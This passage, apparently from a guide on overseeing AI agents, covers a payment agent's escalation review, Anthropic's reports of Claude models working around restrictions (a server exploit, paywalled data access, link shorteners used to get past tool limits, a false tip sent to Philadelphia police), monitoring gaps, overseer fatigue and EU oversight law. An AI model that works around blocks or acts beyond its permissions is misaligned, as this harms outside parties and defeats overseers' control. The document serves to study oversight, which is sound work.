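Once a month, someone who neither requested nor approved the payments should review a sample of them. The sample must include payments the agent never escalated, because it may have failed to ask about some of them. A random sample is good for finding common mistakes but poor for finding rare ones. If 5% of payments were wrong, a reviewer who checked 60 at random would have about a 5% chance of finding no mistakes. The reviewer should therefore also check every case in risky categories, such as payments to new accounts and anything the agent did after the harness blocked it.

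Suppose this search finds that, on the morning of the Hallam invoice, the agent tried to pay Hallam with the company card while Marek was still checking the account. Hallam doesn't take cards, so no money moved and nobody noticed.

The reviewer needs someone to report the incident to, even though the firm lost nothing. At the joinery, that person is the owner, who can stop the agent, block card payments to suppliers, inform the agent's developer and have someone search the log for similar attempts. If money had gone to the wrong account, the owner would also have to call the bank and Hallam. Outsiders also need a way to report problems, because a supplier may be the first to notice a strange message from the agent.

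### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic found workarounds like this one when it searched its own records. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions Claude models took on real websites and servers during tests and in the company's own work. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round a web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

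Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of these cases were forms of "persistence". When Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that does this may never send a question or an approval request, so a firm that oversees only its agents' messages can miss the workaround.

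The case with the clearest timeline is a false tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which banned purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but did not rule out sending an ordinary form. The tip went to spam and never reached the investigators.

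Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

The false tip doesn't really fit the pattern of persistence, because no rule prohibited it. The people who wrote the instructions had listed dangerous actions but left this one out. In the tests of incomplete tasks described earlier, agents rarely asked about a missing limit, so a firm can't expect an agent to point out this kind of gap.

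### What could Anthropic have seen earlier?

The agent's transcript should have contained the tip from the first evening, which means much of the delay came from when people looked and what they looked for. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that most of the cases came from a review that began in July. The review started with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs that might have had internet access. Reviewers looked for severe incidents first, which is reasonable when there may be undiscovered break-ins but can leave milder cases unread for weeks.

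A review can also miss incidents by leaving out relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had missed some transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, which found no other cases as severe.

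Simpler checks might have caught the false tip sooner. The harness could have held every form submission on a live website until a person approved it. It could also have produced a daily list of the outside organisations agents had sent something to. A person who saw "Philadelphia police, tip form" on that list the next morning wouldn't have needed to read transcripts to find the tip. To catch persistence, a firm can flag each case in which an agent fails to do something and then gets the same result another way.

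These suggestions benefit from hindsight. As Rijo notes, Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders can't estimate how many false alarms such checks would produce.

Anthropic has shut down the testing process that sent the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It has also switched off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Its new tooling blocked every case in the report, but new kinds of cases will be a harder test.

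### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Alerts and reviews still depend on a person who can recognise a problem. In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that this person gets worse at the job by doing it, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The user has to keep up with a fast agent while also trying to get their own work done.
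2. The user falls back on shortcuts, such as approving whatever is fluent and looks familiar.
3. Because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice at it and loses some of the knowledge needed to judge it. Beginners may never acquire that knowledge.
4. The worst failures are rare and unfamiliar, so they need exactly the skills that have faded.

There is good evidence for the first two steps, including the approval experiments and the interviews with developers who trusted an agent's plan as a guide to what it would do. The last step is Bainbridge's irony of automation.

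The third step is less certain. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on people's own reports that they have lost skills, and on early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity. Neither measures whether someone can still catch an agent's mistake. Each approval experiment covered a single session, so these experiments may show temporary tiredness but can't show a loss of skill over months. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often than newer ones, which suggests that some people get better at noticing when to step in. But people who were bad at this may have stopped using the product.

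### When hurried approvals become training data

Tired overseers could also make the agents worse, even if nobody intends it. Developers often train language models on human feedback and judge products by how users respond. Suppose a developer counts each approval as a sign that the agent did well. Tired users approve quickly when a summary is confident and easy to skim, so training produces more summaries like that. Users then have less reason to look closely, and their approvals become even less informative.

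Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and don't identify a product in which it has happened. The loop depends on developers treating approval as success without checking whether the approved action was right.

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows how misleading the approval rate could be. People who saw only a short description approved 73% of all requests, while those who saw the evidence organised around the consequence approved 55%. A developer who wanted more approvals would choose the short description, even though people who saw it approved more than twice as many unsafe requests.

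The paper proposes checking approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight was. At the joinery, the monthly review could provide that measure. If Ines approves a payment that later turns out to be wrong, the developer should count the approval as a failure.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Mitchell and colleagues list several remedies that don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. The evidence for them varies:

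| Remedy | How the joinery could use it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate roles | The person who approves a payment doesn't benefit from a quick yes | A sound argument about incentives, but little direct evidence with agents |
| Rotation | Ines and a colleague take turns, and each still pays some invoices by hand | Older research on attention and fading skills, from other kinds of work |
| Breaks | Ines stops approving after a set number of requests | Refusals fell over long sessions, but nobody there tested a break |
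| Planted errors | The harness occasionally shows a fake payment to a wrong account | Good evidence that they reveal missed errors, less that they prevent them |
| Audits | Somebody compares the agent's reports with the log | They have uncovered false reports and unknown incidents |

Breaks alone are unlikely to be enough. Testers in Anthropic's approval experiment approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when their attention was fresh.

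Planted errors give a firm its own estimate of *d*, the share of errors that people catch. The harness must block the fake payment whatever Ines answers. One person's results will be unreliable, because someone who catches half of all errors has a 17% chance of catching three or fewer out of ten. It is better to pool the results and use them to judge the process. The firm should also count refusals of correct payments, or people could do well on the test by refusing everything that looks slightly odd.

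Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring overseers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge staff performance. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers stop asking for information as the stakes rise, and whether an agent's reports become easier to skim as users tire. Both proposals are new and still need testing.

An audit's reliability depends on the person or model doing it. The language model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to check agents' claims often made mistakes. A firm can let a model choose which cases to review, but a person should confirm its findings.

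### Objections to the argument

Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but it doesn't show that users can't adapt. Users are more likely to learn if they find out which of their approvals were mistakes, but few products tell them.

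Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The paper partly accepts this, but argues that explanations can be wrong or anchor people's judgement, and that no screen design can undo the effects of approving requests all day. The evidence is mixed. Hossain and colleagues' best screen led people to refuse far more unsafe requests, a bigger change than a break seems likely to produce. But the redesigned activity log for Magentic-UI didn't help people catch more wrong answers.

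Agents may also become so well aligned with what people want that nobody needs to watch them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences can reward habits that weaken oversight. But Claude Code's automated reviewer already catches far more of the obviously dangerous commands than people do, so a firm can reasonably give that job to software. The firm would still need people for decisions that depend on facts outside the system, such as whether Hallam really changed banks.

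### What does the law require?

As of early December 2026, much of what firms hear about overseeing agents is advice. The main legal duty in Europe, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, doesn't yet apply.

Article 14 covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. An agent that only pays a joinery's timber suppliers would not normally count as high-risk.

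These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment now in force moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain Article 14 and the rules on keeping logs and assigning competent people to oversight. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into regulated products as a safety component.

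The duty may be hard to meet. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but give little attention to whether they realistically can. Awareness of a problem may not be enough. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were no more careful about approvals than those who had not.

Some people already have a legal right to reach a person. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a firm that makes certain significant decisions about someone entirely by machine must let them have a person intervene and contest the decision. This could apply to a refused loan, but not to an ordinary question about a delivery. Directive 2023/2673, which EU countries had to apply from June 2026, covers financial services sold at a distance. If the seller uses an online tool such as a chatbot,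 consumers can ask for a person before signing a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. In these situations, the harness should pass on a clear request for a person without letting the agent decide whether it is warranted.

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. It also advises them to decide which steps need human approval and to check regularly that this oversight still works.

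The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out research priorities and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It is presented as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", so it creates no duties. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles. Besides human oversight, they include giving agents as little access as possible, keeping an auditable record, making agents' behaviour understandable and being able to interrupt them. An approval box that offers only "approve" and "reject" does little to support these other principles.

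Bengio and colleagues also say that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which can leave human operators struggling to check the oversight system. They think better research won't be enough, because existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They want stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use those methods. In the United States, the heads of leading AI companies signed a self-policing agreement in September 2026. ABC News reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", so a police department with a false tip in its records could not enforce it.
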